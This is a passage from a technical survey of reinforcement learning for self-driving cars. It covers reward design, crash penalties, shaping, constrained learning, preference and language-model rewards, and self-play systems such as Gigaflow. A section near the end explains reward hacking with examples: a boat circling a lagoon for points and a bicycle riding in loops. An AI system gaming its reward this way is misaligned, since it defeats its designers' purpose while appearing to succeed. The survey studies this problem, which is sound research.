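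If the car came to one such junction every kilometre, the penalty would have to be about 130 to keep its crash rate no higher than the drunk teenager's.

The last column of the table shows the problem with very large penalties. Suppose a partly trained car has a 10% chance of crashing whenever it goes and hasn't yet learned to brake and then continue. With a penalty of 2, the average reward for going is 0.025, slightly better than the 0 for standing still. With a penalty of 200, the average is −19.8. Training then makes the car less likely to move, and a car that doesn't move collects no examples of safe crossings, so it can get stuck standing still even though a better policy exists.

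This is the usual argument for small penalties, and Knox and colleagues accept that the problem is real. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. The small penalty then helps the car learn without determining how much risk the finished policy takes.

The discount also affects risk tolerance, although Knox and colleagues leave it out of their calculations. With Gigaflow's discount, waiting reduces the discounted reward so little that the highest risk worth taking at the junction falls from 2.9% to 0.11%. To get the same effect from the penalty alone, the designer would have to raise it from 2 to about 59.

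Knox and colleagues also suggest measuring every term in the reward in money. In 2020 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million. If a passenger's time is worth $20 an hour, saving three seconds is worth 1.7 cents, which would justify a one in 700 million risk of killing someone. Comfort and broken traffic laws are harder to price, but other people could at least see and dispute the prices.

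### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for moving towards the goal but didn't penalize it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. It earned rewards on the half of each lap when it approached the goal and lost nothing on the other half. Knox and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of a reward loophole.

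Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 how to add hints without creating this kind of loophole. The designer gives each situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising situations. Moving from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a drive of T steps, these extra rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

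Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets out the rest of the proof. The policy does not affect the starting situation, and the final term goes to zero over an endless drive if the potential is bounded and γ is below 1. Shaping therefore adds the same amount to the return of every policy and does not change which policies are best.

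Suppose the bicycle starts 100 m from the goal, γ is 0.99, and the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres. A bicycle that never moves gets 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 point at every step, which adds up to 100 points after discounting. Riding straight to the goal or circling forever also earns 100 points of shaping reward, so only the true reward for arriving distinguishes the three. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects a common misstatement by noting that single steps around a loop can still earn positive shaping rewards, although no policy can raise its total by looping.

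*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the guarantee holds only if the potential is zero wherever a drive can end. This condition is easy to miss in driving, where many training drives end in a crash. If the potential were the distance covered and a crash left it at 500 instead of resetting it to zero, the car would keep some of those points after crashing.

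Not every hint fits the formula, either. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), researchers proposed a way to convert any reward into a potential, but Behboudian and colleagues later showed that the conversion could change the best policy. Their own method shrinks the shaping reward during training until only the true reward is left. None of these methods helps if the true reward is wrong. If the penalty for a crash is too small, the best policy takes too many risks with or without shaping.

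### A reward built on route completion

In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) started from Roach, a popular CARLA planner, and removed most of the reward terms that hint at how to drive. Roach's reward adds up terms for matching a target speed, position and heading. Hand-written rules compute these targets, so the policy gets the most reward by driving the way those rules prescribe, even where the rules are poor. Some cars trained with the Roach reward also learned to wait at green lights.

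Their own reward is

rₜ = RCₜ × ∏pₜ − T

where RCₜ is the percentage of the route that the car completes in this step. The factors pₜ are 1 when the car drives properly and lower when it breaks a minor rule, so speeding makes a stretch of road worth less. A collision or other serious infraction ends the drive. T is an additional penalty of 1 for collisions and red lights, and 0 otherwise. A whole route is worth 100 points, so a car can't earn more by waiting.

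They trained policies with both rewards using PPO and tested them on 36 CARLA routes. The driving score, from 0 to 100, is route completion multiplied by a penalty for infractions. The outcome depended on the mini-batch size, the number of samples used for each update to the network.

| Reward | Driving score, mini-batch of 256 | Driving score, mini-batch of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
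| CaRL | 21 | 38 |

With the larger mini-batches, training with the Roach reward got stuck on policies that didn't drive at all on many routes, because a stationary car still scores well for position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger mini-batches smooth out the noise that would otherwise help training escape such a poor solution. Large mini-batches matter because they let many simulators run in parallel. With its simpler reward, the team could train on 300 million steps instead of 10 million, and the resulting policy scored 64. Roach with its original settings scored 22, and PlanT, an imitation planner, scored 62.

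The simpler reward explains only part of the gap between 22 and 64. When each reward was trained with the mini-batch size that suited it better, the scores were 38 and 34, a difference within the variation between training runs. Most of the later gain came from extra training that couldn't have improved results with the Roach reward in the same way.

Rule-based planners also still scored higher than CaRL. PDM-Lite scored 73 on the CARLA routes, although it receives details of the staged hazards that no perception system could supply. On nuPlan with reactive traffic, CaRL scored 90.6, the highest of the learned planners, while the rule-based PDM-Closed scored 92.1. nuPlan keeps simulating after the car arrives, so Jaeger and colleagues had to add a bonus for each further step as an incentive to keep avoiding infractions.

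All of these planners get exact positions from the simulator, and CaRL has not driven a real car. In CARLA it sometimes misses motorway exits. It also trained in the same towns where it was tested.

CaRL's reward would also fail Knox and colleagues' preference test. Driving halfway and crashing earns 50 − 1 = 49 points, while staying parked earns 0. A crash loses points mainly because the car can't finish the route, so the loss shrinks as the car nears its destination. The loss is 51 points at the halfway mark but only 2 with 1% of the route left, although the crash would hurt people just as much.

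### Limits instead of penalties

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the crash penalty with a limit. It looks for the policy with the highest average return J_R among those whose average cost J_C, such as the number of collisions per drive, stays within a budget d:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a policy with a return of 90 and a cost of 12 to one with a return of 70 and a cost of 5. If the cost budget is 8, only the second policy is allowed. A designer who instead subtracts a penalty of w points per unit of cost would get the same choice only if w is more than about 2.86, the value at which 90 − 12w equals 70 − 5w. But the designer can't know this number before training has produced the policies.

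The most common method searches for the number during training. It maximises

J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where λ is called a Lagrange multiplier and works like an adjustable penalty. As *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, λ rises while the policy exceeds its budget and falls once it is within it. At the junction, the designer could set a limit of one crash in 2,000 crossings and let training find the penalty of about 130.

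Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested a version of this method in the simulator MetaDrive, on its largest map with its densest traffic. The cost signal in driving benchmarks usually appears only at the moment of collision, so they added signals from CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a written description, to give earlier warning. The rate of catastrophes fell from 31.6% to 19.4%. But in separate tests they found no evidence that the CLIP signals anticipated collisions, and the signals hardly affected λ, so early warning doesn't seem to explain the improvement.

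Tetteh and Fleming also warn that a limit on the cost per drive can favour policies that make little progress. A parked car never exceeds its collision limit, so such a limit can lead to standing still, just as a large penalty can.

The limit also applies to an average. If it allows one crash per 1,000 crossings, a car could cross 99 junctions without risk, take a 10% risk of crashing at the hundredth, and still meet it. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes two ways to make the limit stricter. One gives each situation its own multiplier, λ(s). The other adds a safety layer that replaces a risky action with the nearest one that meets the limit, but this layer relies on a learned estimate of risk and can fail where that estimate is wrong. While λ is still rising, the policy may break the limit many times, which is acceptable in a simulator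 but not on a road.

### Rewards learned from human preferences

It is often easier to say which of two drives is better than to choose a weight. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of short clips, and a network learns a reward R that accounts for their choices. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) gives the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers clip a to clip b:

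P(a preferred to b) = exp(R(a)) / (exp(R(a)) + exp(R(b)))

If R(a) is 1 point higher than R(b), the predicted probability that a person prefers clip a to clip b is 73%. Training adjusts R to make the recorded choices as likely as possible. The policy then trains on R, and people compare clips of its new behaviour.

*Learning Personalized Driving Styles via Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes using a reward learned from human feedback for lane changes. Most work on driving now skips the learned reward and trains the policy directly to favour the preferred path over the rejected one, according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) cautions that this direct training can become unstable when used alone, and combines it with scores from hand-written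 rules.

People's judgements also vary. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), Ma, Subramanian and colleagues asked ten people who knew the racing game Gran Turismo 7 to compare pairs of simulated drivers. They agreed with one another 78.5% of the time. They may have disagreed partly because they were judging different things. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) distinguishes judging a clip by the rewards it contains from judging it by the quality of the decisions. If a car pulls out recklessly but avoids a crash, a person might mark it down for the decision, while the formula treats that rating as a judgement of the result alone.

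Preferences are also a poor guide to how much risk is acceptable. Almost everyone would choose a clip without a crash over a clip with one. The formula fits such unanimous answers better as the gap between the two rewards grows, so the answers show that a crash is worse but not whether the penalty should be 2 points or 200. To determine the size of the penalty, people would have to weigh choices such as a three-second wait against a 1% chance of a crash, and few can judge those reliably from video.

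*Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the simulator's reward and adds the learned one to it, so the designer has another weight to choose. Knox and colleagues raise the more basic problem that nobody can fully check a learned reward for driving without already knowing the right one. Their own checks would catch only some of the errors.

### Rewards written by language models

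Ma and colleagues had a language model write the reward for a Gran Turismo driver. They gave the model a list of the game's variables and one instruction, to "win races while obeying standard motorsport rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Their benchmark was GT Sophy, which beats top human players at the game and uses a reward that experts refined over a long period.

In each round, the model wrote ten reward functions as computer code, including the weights. A filter kept the five that best matched earlier judgements, and the team trained a driver on each. A second model then compared the drivers in pairs, using video and driving data, and picked the best. A researcher watched that driver and wrote comments, which went into the instructions for the next round. After four rounds, the team trained the final drivers for longer.

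To test the drivers, the team started each one in last place against 19 of the game's built-in opponents. A driver failed if it spent more time touching other cars or driving off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy drivers. The team ran the whole process ten times and compared it with two simpler versions.

| Method | Runs that passed | Runs that beat GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
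| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten rewards per round, with comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The human comments made the biggest difference to whether a driver raced cleanly. The model that compared drivers agreed with people 74% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another, so it could replace them in choosing the best driver, but language-model comments could not replace the researcher's. The filter probably contributed little, because it needed about 100 earlier judgements to be clearly better than chance and each run produced at most 40.

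The method also requires a lot of computation. Training one GT Sophy driver takes about ten days on a graphics processor and a dozen PlayStation 4 consoles, and the four rounds before the final run together need about four times as much training. The test covered only one car on one track. Time spent touching other cars is a rough measure of sportsmanship, and it would be less suitable for public roads, where brief contact with a pedestrian matters far more than long contact with another car's bumper.

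A model can also score the driving directly instead of writing a reward formula. In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) used CLIP to compare overhead views of a CARLA scene with descriptions of good and bad driving. When a detector found a potential hazard, a larger model examined several frames and described the risk. Both models ran only during training, so they didn't slow down the finished policy. Its collision severity was 1.75 km/h, versus 10.09 km/h for the strongest comparable method.

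Huang and colleagues then removed the explicit collision penalties, and the car still rarely crashed. They attribute this to the models' ability to recognize risk. Tetteh and Fleming's results are a reason for caution about that explanation, since their policy also became safer with CLIP signals that showed no sign of predicting collisions. If the car still lost its later rewards after a crash, as in CaRL, that loss could also account for some of the improvement.

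## How well can a car learn to drive against copies of itself?

A car that learns by trial and error needs traffic to practise in. Vehicles replayed from recordings don't react to the car, and rule-based vehicles react in the same few ways throughout training. In self-play, copies of the driving policy being trained control the other vehicles, so each update to the policy also changes the traffic.

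### Why the traffic gets harder

At the start of training, the cars act almost at random and most soon crash. The policy first learns to stay on the road and avoid whatever is in front of it. Once most cars can do that, they survive long enough to reach junctions, where the policy can practise finding a gap in moving traffic. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes this as an automatic curriculum, because the traffic becomes more competent along with the policy and nobody has to design the lessons.

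*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) points out that most of the successes of self-play come from zero-sum games such as chess and Go. In those games, a better opponent is always harder to beat, because one player's gain is the other's loss. In driving, better copies produce faster, denser traffic with more competition for gaps, but they also make fewer mistakes. A policy that meets only competent copies therefore gets little practice with bad drivers. Gigaflow, the largest demonstration of self-play for driving, deals with this by giving the copies different priorities.

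### Gigaflow's roads and drivers

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used eight synthetic maps with a total of 136 km of road. The simulator randomly stretches, slants and flips the maps, and flipping turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic. It places up to 150 road users on a map, in random positions and facing random directions, and gives each a goal anywhere on the map, often with waypoints. The training uses no scripted scenes or recordings of human driving.

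One policy controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. The policy and the value network together have six million adjustable numbers, few enough for eight graphics processors to compute 7.4 million decisions per second. The policy receives the size and handling of the vehicle it controls, so a narrow vehicle can squeeze past an obstacle, and a long one makes a three-point turn where a small car would make a U-turn. All of these road users move according to the same equations. *SHRED* (2026), a later self-play system, uses separate equations for vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.

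The policy also receives the positions, headings and speeds of nearby road users, but not their goals or acceleration, so it has to infer from a car's movements whether the car is about to turn.

### Reward conditioning

Each road user in Gigaflow has its own reward. The terms are the same for all of them: reaching goals, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane, obeying lights and stop signs, and driving smoothly. The simulator draws the weights at random for each one and includes them in what the policy observes. This is called reward conditioning. For road user i, the reward and the policy are

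rᵢ = Σₖ wᵢₖ fₖ  and  πθ(a | oᵢ, wᵢ)

where fₖ is the value of reward term k, wᵢₖ is that road user's weight on it, and oᵢ is everything else it observes.

The junction example from the earlier sections shows why the policy needs to know the weights. Suppose pulling out saves three seconds and has a 1% chance of causing a crash. A car with a crash penalty of 2 should go, because it gains from pulling out whenever the risk is below 2.9%. A car with a penalty of 20 should wait, because its limit is 0.32%. The policy can learn both behaviours only if it observes the penalty. Otherwise it has to treat both cars alike, and with equal numbers of each it would do best by acting as if the penalty were 11, the average. The limit would then be 0.58%, so both cars would wait.

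The random weights also make the traffic more varied. Some drivers are cautious, others often run red lights, and a few will drive against the flow. A car observes only its own weights, so it has to be ready for any of these drivers. Sisask and colleagues tried to reproduce Gigaflow in Tartu and did not reach its performance. They also found that conditioning produced the variety they intended.

After training, the designer can make the car more cautious without retraining it, by changing the reward weights its policy takes as input. Someone still has to decide how cautious the car should be, but they can first watch the same policy drive with different weights.

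### How merging emerged

The reward has no term for merging. To see when the policy learned to merge, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues blocked all but one lane of a simulated highway and ran the scene 100 times at several stages of training, with copies of the policy driving every car. The training times below assume Gigaflow's average speed of 4.4 billion steps an hour.

| Steps of training | Approximate time | Behaviour at the bottleneck |
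|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1.4 minutes | Cars leave their lanes and crash |
| 1 billion | 14 minutes | Cars avoid collisions, but only those on the right get through |
| 5 billion | 1.1 hours | Cars merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually fail |
| 10 billion | 2.3 hours | Cars in the left lane sometimes merge |
| 100 billion | 23 hours | Every car gets through without incident |

A car on the left has to cross several lanes and needs a gap in each. Learning to merge from there took about a hundred times as much training as the first successes on the right. A harder test, in which three streams of traffic merge without traffic lights, took a trillion steps to master. Cars turning right succeeded first, followed by those turning left or making U-turns.

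The full training run is a trillion steps and covers 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving at an average of about 19 km/h. It takes just under ten days on one computer with eight graphics processors. The researchers put the cost at under $5 per million km, so the whole run would cost less than $8,000.

### Scores in other people's simulators

The team then tested one policy in CARLA, nuPlan and Waymax without training it on any of their recorded scenes, and reported that it beat the best specialised planner in all three. *DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the carmaker Xiaomi, lists its score on nuPlan with reactive traffic as 93.8 out of 100, against 92.1 for the rule-based PDM-Closed.

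The two benchmarks score driving differently. CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle. nuPlan strongly rewards progress and does not count red-light violations, so a high nuPlan score is not evidence that a car stops at red lights. Doing well on both benchmarks suggests that the policy had not simply adapted to one scoring rule.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also examined every collision in nuPlan and Waymax.

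| Their finding | nuPlan | Waymax |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes tested | 1,118 | 44,097 |
| Collisions | 15 | 187 |
| Faulty starting position or sensor noise | 9 | 78 |
| Caused by other road users | 6 | 104 |
| Avoidable, with the policy at fault | 0 | 5 |

Four of the six nuPlan collisions in the fourth row involved pedestrians who walked into the car while it was stopped or taking evasive action. In the other two, another vehicle ignored a traffic light. Simulated vehicles caused all 104 Waymax collisions by making a crash unavoidable, for example by swerving into the car. In CARLA, the team attributed 33% of all infractions to gridlock caused by the simulator's own traffic, 20% to pedestrians and cyclists darting into the road, and 16% to imprecise checks for stop signs and red lights.

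The team judged its own policy, although it also released videos of every infraction. Faulty scenes lower every planner's score, so a fair comparison with another planner would require the same analysis of that planner's crashes. The scenes begin with the recorded positions of real road users, but variants of the Intelligent Driver Model then control the other vehicles, so the traffic is less human than the paper's phrase "amidst human drivers" suggests. The results show that the policy can drive among cars that aren't its copies, but they don't show that it can negotiate with people.

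### What "17.5 years between incidents" measures

Gigaflow's best-known result is from a separate test in its own simulator, where the trained policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. Sisask and colleagues describe these incidents as collisions or departures from the road. For reference, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues mention that American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, and drivers in San Francisco as little as 24,800 km per crash.

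Copies of the policy drove all the other vehicles in this test, each with weights that put safety first. The test included none of the reckless drivers used in training. The team also reduced the random disturbances to the vehicles' movements and let the policy act more often than in training. The simulator supplied the positions of nearby objects, so a camera missing a pedestrian could not cause a crash. Later projects, including *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, use self-play to train policies that drive from camera images.

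The Waymax results give a rough idea of how much these conditions matter. Each of the 44,097 scenes covers less than 100 m, so together they cover less than 4,410 km. The policy had five avoidable, at-fault collisions in that distance, which is at least one every 880 km or so. That rate is more than 3,000 times higher than one every 3 million km. Five collisions are too few for a precise rate, recorded scenes may be harder than average driving, and the team found that perception errors or erratic traffic contributed to these crashes. But the gap is still too large to treat 17.5 years as an estimate of how the policy would do in other traffic.

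The researchers present the figure as evidence that the traffic simulator is robust, and it supports that claim well, because long simulations are of little use if the traffic keeps crashing. They also say that any claim about physical cars would first require methods for transferring the policy out of simulation.

### TerraZero and DriveRL

In 2026, two companies reported systems that they say improve on Gigaflow. Applied Intuition, which makes software for automated vehicles, developed TerraZero, and Xiaomi's *DriveZero* describes a planner called DriveRL. The developers reported all the figures below except DriveRL's speed, which is calculated from the size and length of its training run.

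| | Gigaflow | TerraZero | DriveRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of roads and scenes | Eight synthetic maps, altered at random | Waymo, nuPlan and CARLA maps with generated scenes | 922,703 recorded nuPlan scenes |
| Other traffic in training | Copies | Copies and rule-based road users | Replayed and rule-based traffic |
| Speed | 1.2 million steps a second on 8 processors | 2.8 million on 8 processors | About 0.7 million on 96 processors |
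| nuPlan, reactive traffic | 93.8 | Claims first place | 94.3 |

Wu and colleagues criticise Gigaflow for training on variations of a few artificial maps. For TerraZero, they combine real road layouts from the Waymo and nuPlan datasets with five of CARLA's synthetic towns, then add construction zones, crashed cars and jaywalking pedestrians, none of which Gigaflow has. They report that a single TerraZero policy came first among fully learned planners on the standard nuPlan test and on InterPlan, which tests rarer and more difficult interactions. They also report that the policy learned to drive on the left without anyone teaching it to.

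The speed comparison between TerraZero and Gigaflow is less favourable to TerraZero than it looks. It lists Gigaflow at 530,000 steps a second, its speed without advantage filtering, instead of the 1.2 million it reaches with filtering. The steps may also differ in length. Gigaflow's last 0.3 seconds, while *TerraTransfer++* (2026), which trains a planner in TerraZero, uses 0.1-second steps. If TerraZero's 2.8 million steps a second are also 0.1 seconds long, it simulates about 78 hours of driving each second, compared with about 100 for Gigaflow at its full speed.

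DriveRL's main results come from training without self-play. The policy controls one car, and the other vehicles replay recordings or follow rules. This needs much less experience, about 52 billion steps compared with Gigaflow's trillion. Both used roughly 2,000 processor-hours, though the processors may not have been equally fast.

nuPlan tests planners in the same kinds of traffic that DriveRL trained in, which probably helps its score. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, measured this effect in another simulator. Policies that had trained only against replayed human traffic caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of scenes with such traffic, but their collision rate rose to 0.8–1.2% when copies drove the other cars.

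*DriveZero* also tests a version of DriveRL trained in traffic that includes copies of itself. This improved the nuPlan score only slightly, and the Xiaomi team suspects that more natural interaction earns no credit against the benchmark's rule-based cars. The team still chose self-play for its test vehicles. Its road evidence is a demonstration in dense city traffic, with no crash rate reported.

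DriveRL also beats the recorded human drive in every nuPlan test that the report includes. With reactive traffic it scores 94.3 to the human's 80.3, but the human's car only repeats its recording and cannot adapt when the cars around it respond to the new situation. When all the traffic follows the recording, the scores are 95.2 and 93.5. The companies behind DriveRL and TerraZero both claim first place on nuPlan. Both claims cannot be correct at the same date, and the report offers no direct comparison to settle them because its comparison table leaves out TerraZero. The table also gives the earlier planner CaRL 93.1 with reactive traffic, while CaRL's developers reported 90.6.

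### Conventions that people don't share

Copies can cooperate perfectly by following a rule that no human uses. Suppose two cars meet head-on in a narrow street. If both swerve to their own right, or both to their own left, they pass and each earns 1 point. Otherwise they crash and each loses 1. If the copies swerve right with probability p, the average rewards are

right: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1  left: (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

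When p, the probability that a copy swerves right, is 0.5, neither choice is better. If chance moves p to 0.52, swerving right earns 0.04 and swerving left earns −0.04. Training then raises p, which makes swerving right better still, until every copy does it. If chance had moved p to 0.48, every copy would have ended up swerving left. Cars in either group would never crash among themselves, so more self-play would never reveal that a car from the second group crashes every time it meets a human who swerves right.

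A reward for staying in the correct lane solves this problem, but other conventions are harder to specify, such as who goes first at an unmarked junction or how large a gap signals that another car may merge. Cornelisse and colleagues warn that a car rewarded only for arriving safely might learn to drive to its destination in reverse. They also cite the card game Hanabi and the strategy game Diplomacy, where programs trained by self-play developed conventions that worked poorly with human partners.

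Gigaflow's random weights offer some protection, because a car can't rely on the others to behave the same way. But the variety covers only the settings the designers thought to vary. On the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which compares simulated traffic with recorded traffic, Gigaflow scored 0.62 for realism, higher than several methods trained on human data but well below newer ones.

### Adding a little human driving

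Human-regularised self-play adds a penalty for departing from human behaviour. Cornelisse and colleagues first train a small imitation policy, τ, on recorded driving. They then train the self-play policy, π, to minimise

L(θ) = L_PPO(θ) + λ E[ D_KL( τ(· | o) ‖ πθ(· | o) ) ]

Here L_PPO is the PPO objective with its sign reversed, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and E averages over the situations that the self-play policy reaches. As in GRPO, D_KL measures the distance between the two policies. If the imitation policy yields at a junction 80% of the time and the self-play policy yields 10% of the time, D_KL is 1.36. If the self-play policy instead yields 60% of the time, D_KL falls to 0.09. The self-play policy can still depart from the human example when the reward for doing so is large enough.

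An early version, human-regularised PPO, achieved this but drove less safely than plain PPO. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) compares the two over ten training runs on 50 scenes. The average collision rate was 4.98% with the human penalty and 3.33% without it, and cars trained with the penalty also left the road more often. The simulator of the time was slow, and Cornelisse and colleagues note that the main policies in that work trained on only 140 million steps, whereas their own trained on 20 billion.

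*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger human reference, a large model that predicts how all the road users in a scene will move. It added a similar penalty for departing from the model's predictions and a reward of log π_ref(a | s), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the chosen action. An action with a probability of 0.5 gets −0.69, while one with 0.01 gets −4.61. Realism rose from 0.710 with plain PPO to 0.741, compared with 0.716 for a human-regularised version of PPO and 0.766 for the best imitation model. The team reports fewer collisions than with the imitation models, and the finished policy simulates traffic almost ten times as fast. But pedestrians and cyclists followed recorded human movements in the main training runs, so some of the human influence may have come from those recordings.

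Cornelisse and colleagues avoided this by having copies of the same driving policy control every road user during training. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They then tested the policies alongside replayed human traffic in 10,000 unfamiliar scenes from Waymo's recordings.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal without incident |
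|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds and raised realism from 0.680 to 0.725. More data did not improve realism further. The share of crashes with a change in speed above 15 mph, where the risk of serious injury rises substantially, also fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. But the car left the road more than twice as often, so its overall success rate hardly changed.

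Some of the improvement may have little to do with conventions. Cars trained without human data finished their drives in 3.8 seconds on average, compared with 6.4 seconds for those trained with it, and drove through small gaps at high speed. The reward contained no term for speed limits or comfort, and discounting favours arriving early. Adding those terms, as Gigaflow does, could correct some of this behaviour. The experiment doesn't show how much 30 minutes of human data would improve a policy already trained with them.

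The replayed drivers also never respond to the car, so the test can't show whether a human would understand what it was about to do and make room. On the 200 most difficult interactive scenes, the policies trained with human data had at-fault collisions in 2.1–2.8% of cases, but still did better than the policies trained without it. Some of those collisions were almost unavoidable because a recorded car cut in abruptly.

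## When does the system earn its reward without driving as intended?

In reward hacking, a policy earns a high reward but defeats the designer's purpose. The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program trained on the game's score. The program found a lagoon where the boat could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. The boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20% more on average than human players. The points for targets were a shaping reward that wasn't based on a potential, and Google DeepMind (2020) explains that they changed the best policy to going in circles.

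### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues define the problem with two reward functions in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). The true reward captures what the designer wants, even if nobody has written it down, and the proxy is the reward used in training. Let J₁(π) be the average return of policy π under the true reward and J₂(π) its average return under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

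J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

The rewards are hackable if some policy π′ drives better than another policy π, but π earns a higher proxy return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable, and raising the proxy return can never lower the true return.

At the junction from the earlier sections, suppose the designer thinks a crash is as bad as losing 200 points but trains the system with a penalty of 2. If going carries a 10% crash risk, switching from standing still to going raises the proxy return (calculated with the penalty of 2) from 0 to 0.025, but lowers the true return (calculated with the penalty of 200) from 0 to −19.8, so the rewards are hackable.

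Skalse and colleagues also ask when a designer can safely leave something out of a reward. In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the owner values each clean room at 1 point. A proxy that omits the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. Roughly, omissions are safe if everything left out matters less in total than any single thing the proxy includes. A driving reward that omits red lights would fail this test, since obeying them matters more than a metre of progress.

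If policies can choose actions at random with any probabilities, almost every pair of rewards is hackable. The only exceptions are pairs that rank all policies identically and pairs in which one reward gives every policy the same return. The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation. Even two rewards that differ only in whether the crash penalty is 199 or 200 are hackable, because some change in the mix of safe and risky actions slightly raises the return under the first and slightly lowers it under the second.

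The definition is therefore very strict. It shows that a higher score could mean worse driving, but not that training will find such a policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines hacking more narrowly, as occurring when a policy trained on the proxy has a lower true return than some base policy, such as typical human driving. A car that exploits one loophole but still drives better than people would not count as hacking.

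When a system earns its reward without driving as intended, the fix depends on the cause. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flawed rewards, which need rewriting, from training environments with bugs or missing constraints, which need repair. The boundary between the two is fuzzy because the reward and the environment together define the task.

### The Tartu experiment

Sisask and colleagues based their attempt to reproduce Gigaflow on a map of Tartu. The map has 436 km of lanes, and its junctions have up to 16 incoming lanes. Each simulated drive takes place in a 200-metre square with 32 vehicles, ranging from bicycles to buses. There are also up to 48 stationary vehicles near the roadside, and pedestrians cross the road along fixed paths. Each of the 32 vehicles gets up to eight waypoints, about five seconds apart at the speed limit.

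| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint | 0.25 |
| Hitting a vehicle or the road border at v metres per second | −C(1 + 0.1v), with C up to 1 |
| Crossing a red stop line | Down to −1 |
| Accelerating, braking or cornering at more than 3 m/s² | Down to −0.01 per step |
| Driving against the direction of the lane | Down to about −0.025 per step |

Smaller rewards encourage each vehicle to stay near the lane centre, point along the lane and keep moving. As in Gigaflow, each vehicle has its own randomly drawn weights for most terms. The reward has no terms for stop signs, yielding or letting pedestrians cross. The map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line. The team treated every such line as a yield line because yield signs are much more common in Tartu.

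The team trained two small networks, a Deep Sets model and a Transformer, each with about 600,000 parameters, a tenth of Gigaflow's size. Each trained for 8–10 days on one graphics processor. The Deep Sets model collected 630 years of driving and the slower Transformer 57 years, compared with Gigaflow's 9,500. For the tests, they set every reward weight to its maximum.

| Test | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
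|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA Leaderboard 1.0, driving score | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| LAV routes in CARLA, driving score | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| Longest6 routes in CARLA, driving score | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax, collision rate | 4.32% | 2.20% | 0.43% |

Of the two Tartu policies, the Transformer completed more of the distance on the Leaderboard routes, 84% against 56% for the Deep Sets model, but committed more infractions. Across all three CARLA benchmarks, it had 15 vehicle collisions and one pedestrian collision, a record broadly similar to Gigaflow's. Much of the Transformer's score deficit came from breaking traffic rules.

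Some failures had little to do with rules. The policies left the planned route in 45% of scenarios, often when stopped vehicles blocked the way to a waypoint, and got stuck in 17%. Sometimes the car got stuck because it pulled out to pass another vehicle and met oncoming traffic, and both sides braked and stayed stopped. The team also reviewed 56 failures in Waymax. In 20% of them, another vehicle appeared in front of the car or overlapping it at the start, and in 18% the car drove too close to the road edge and hit it.

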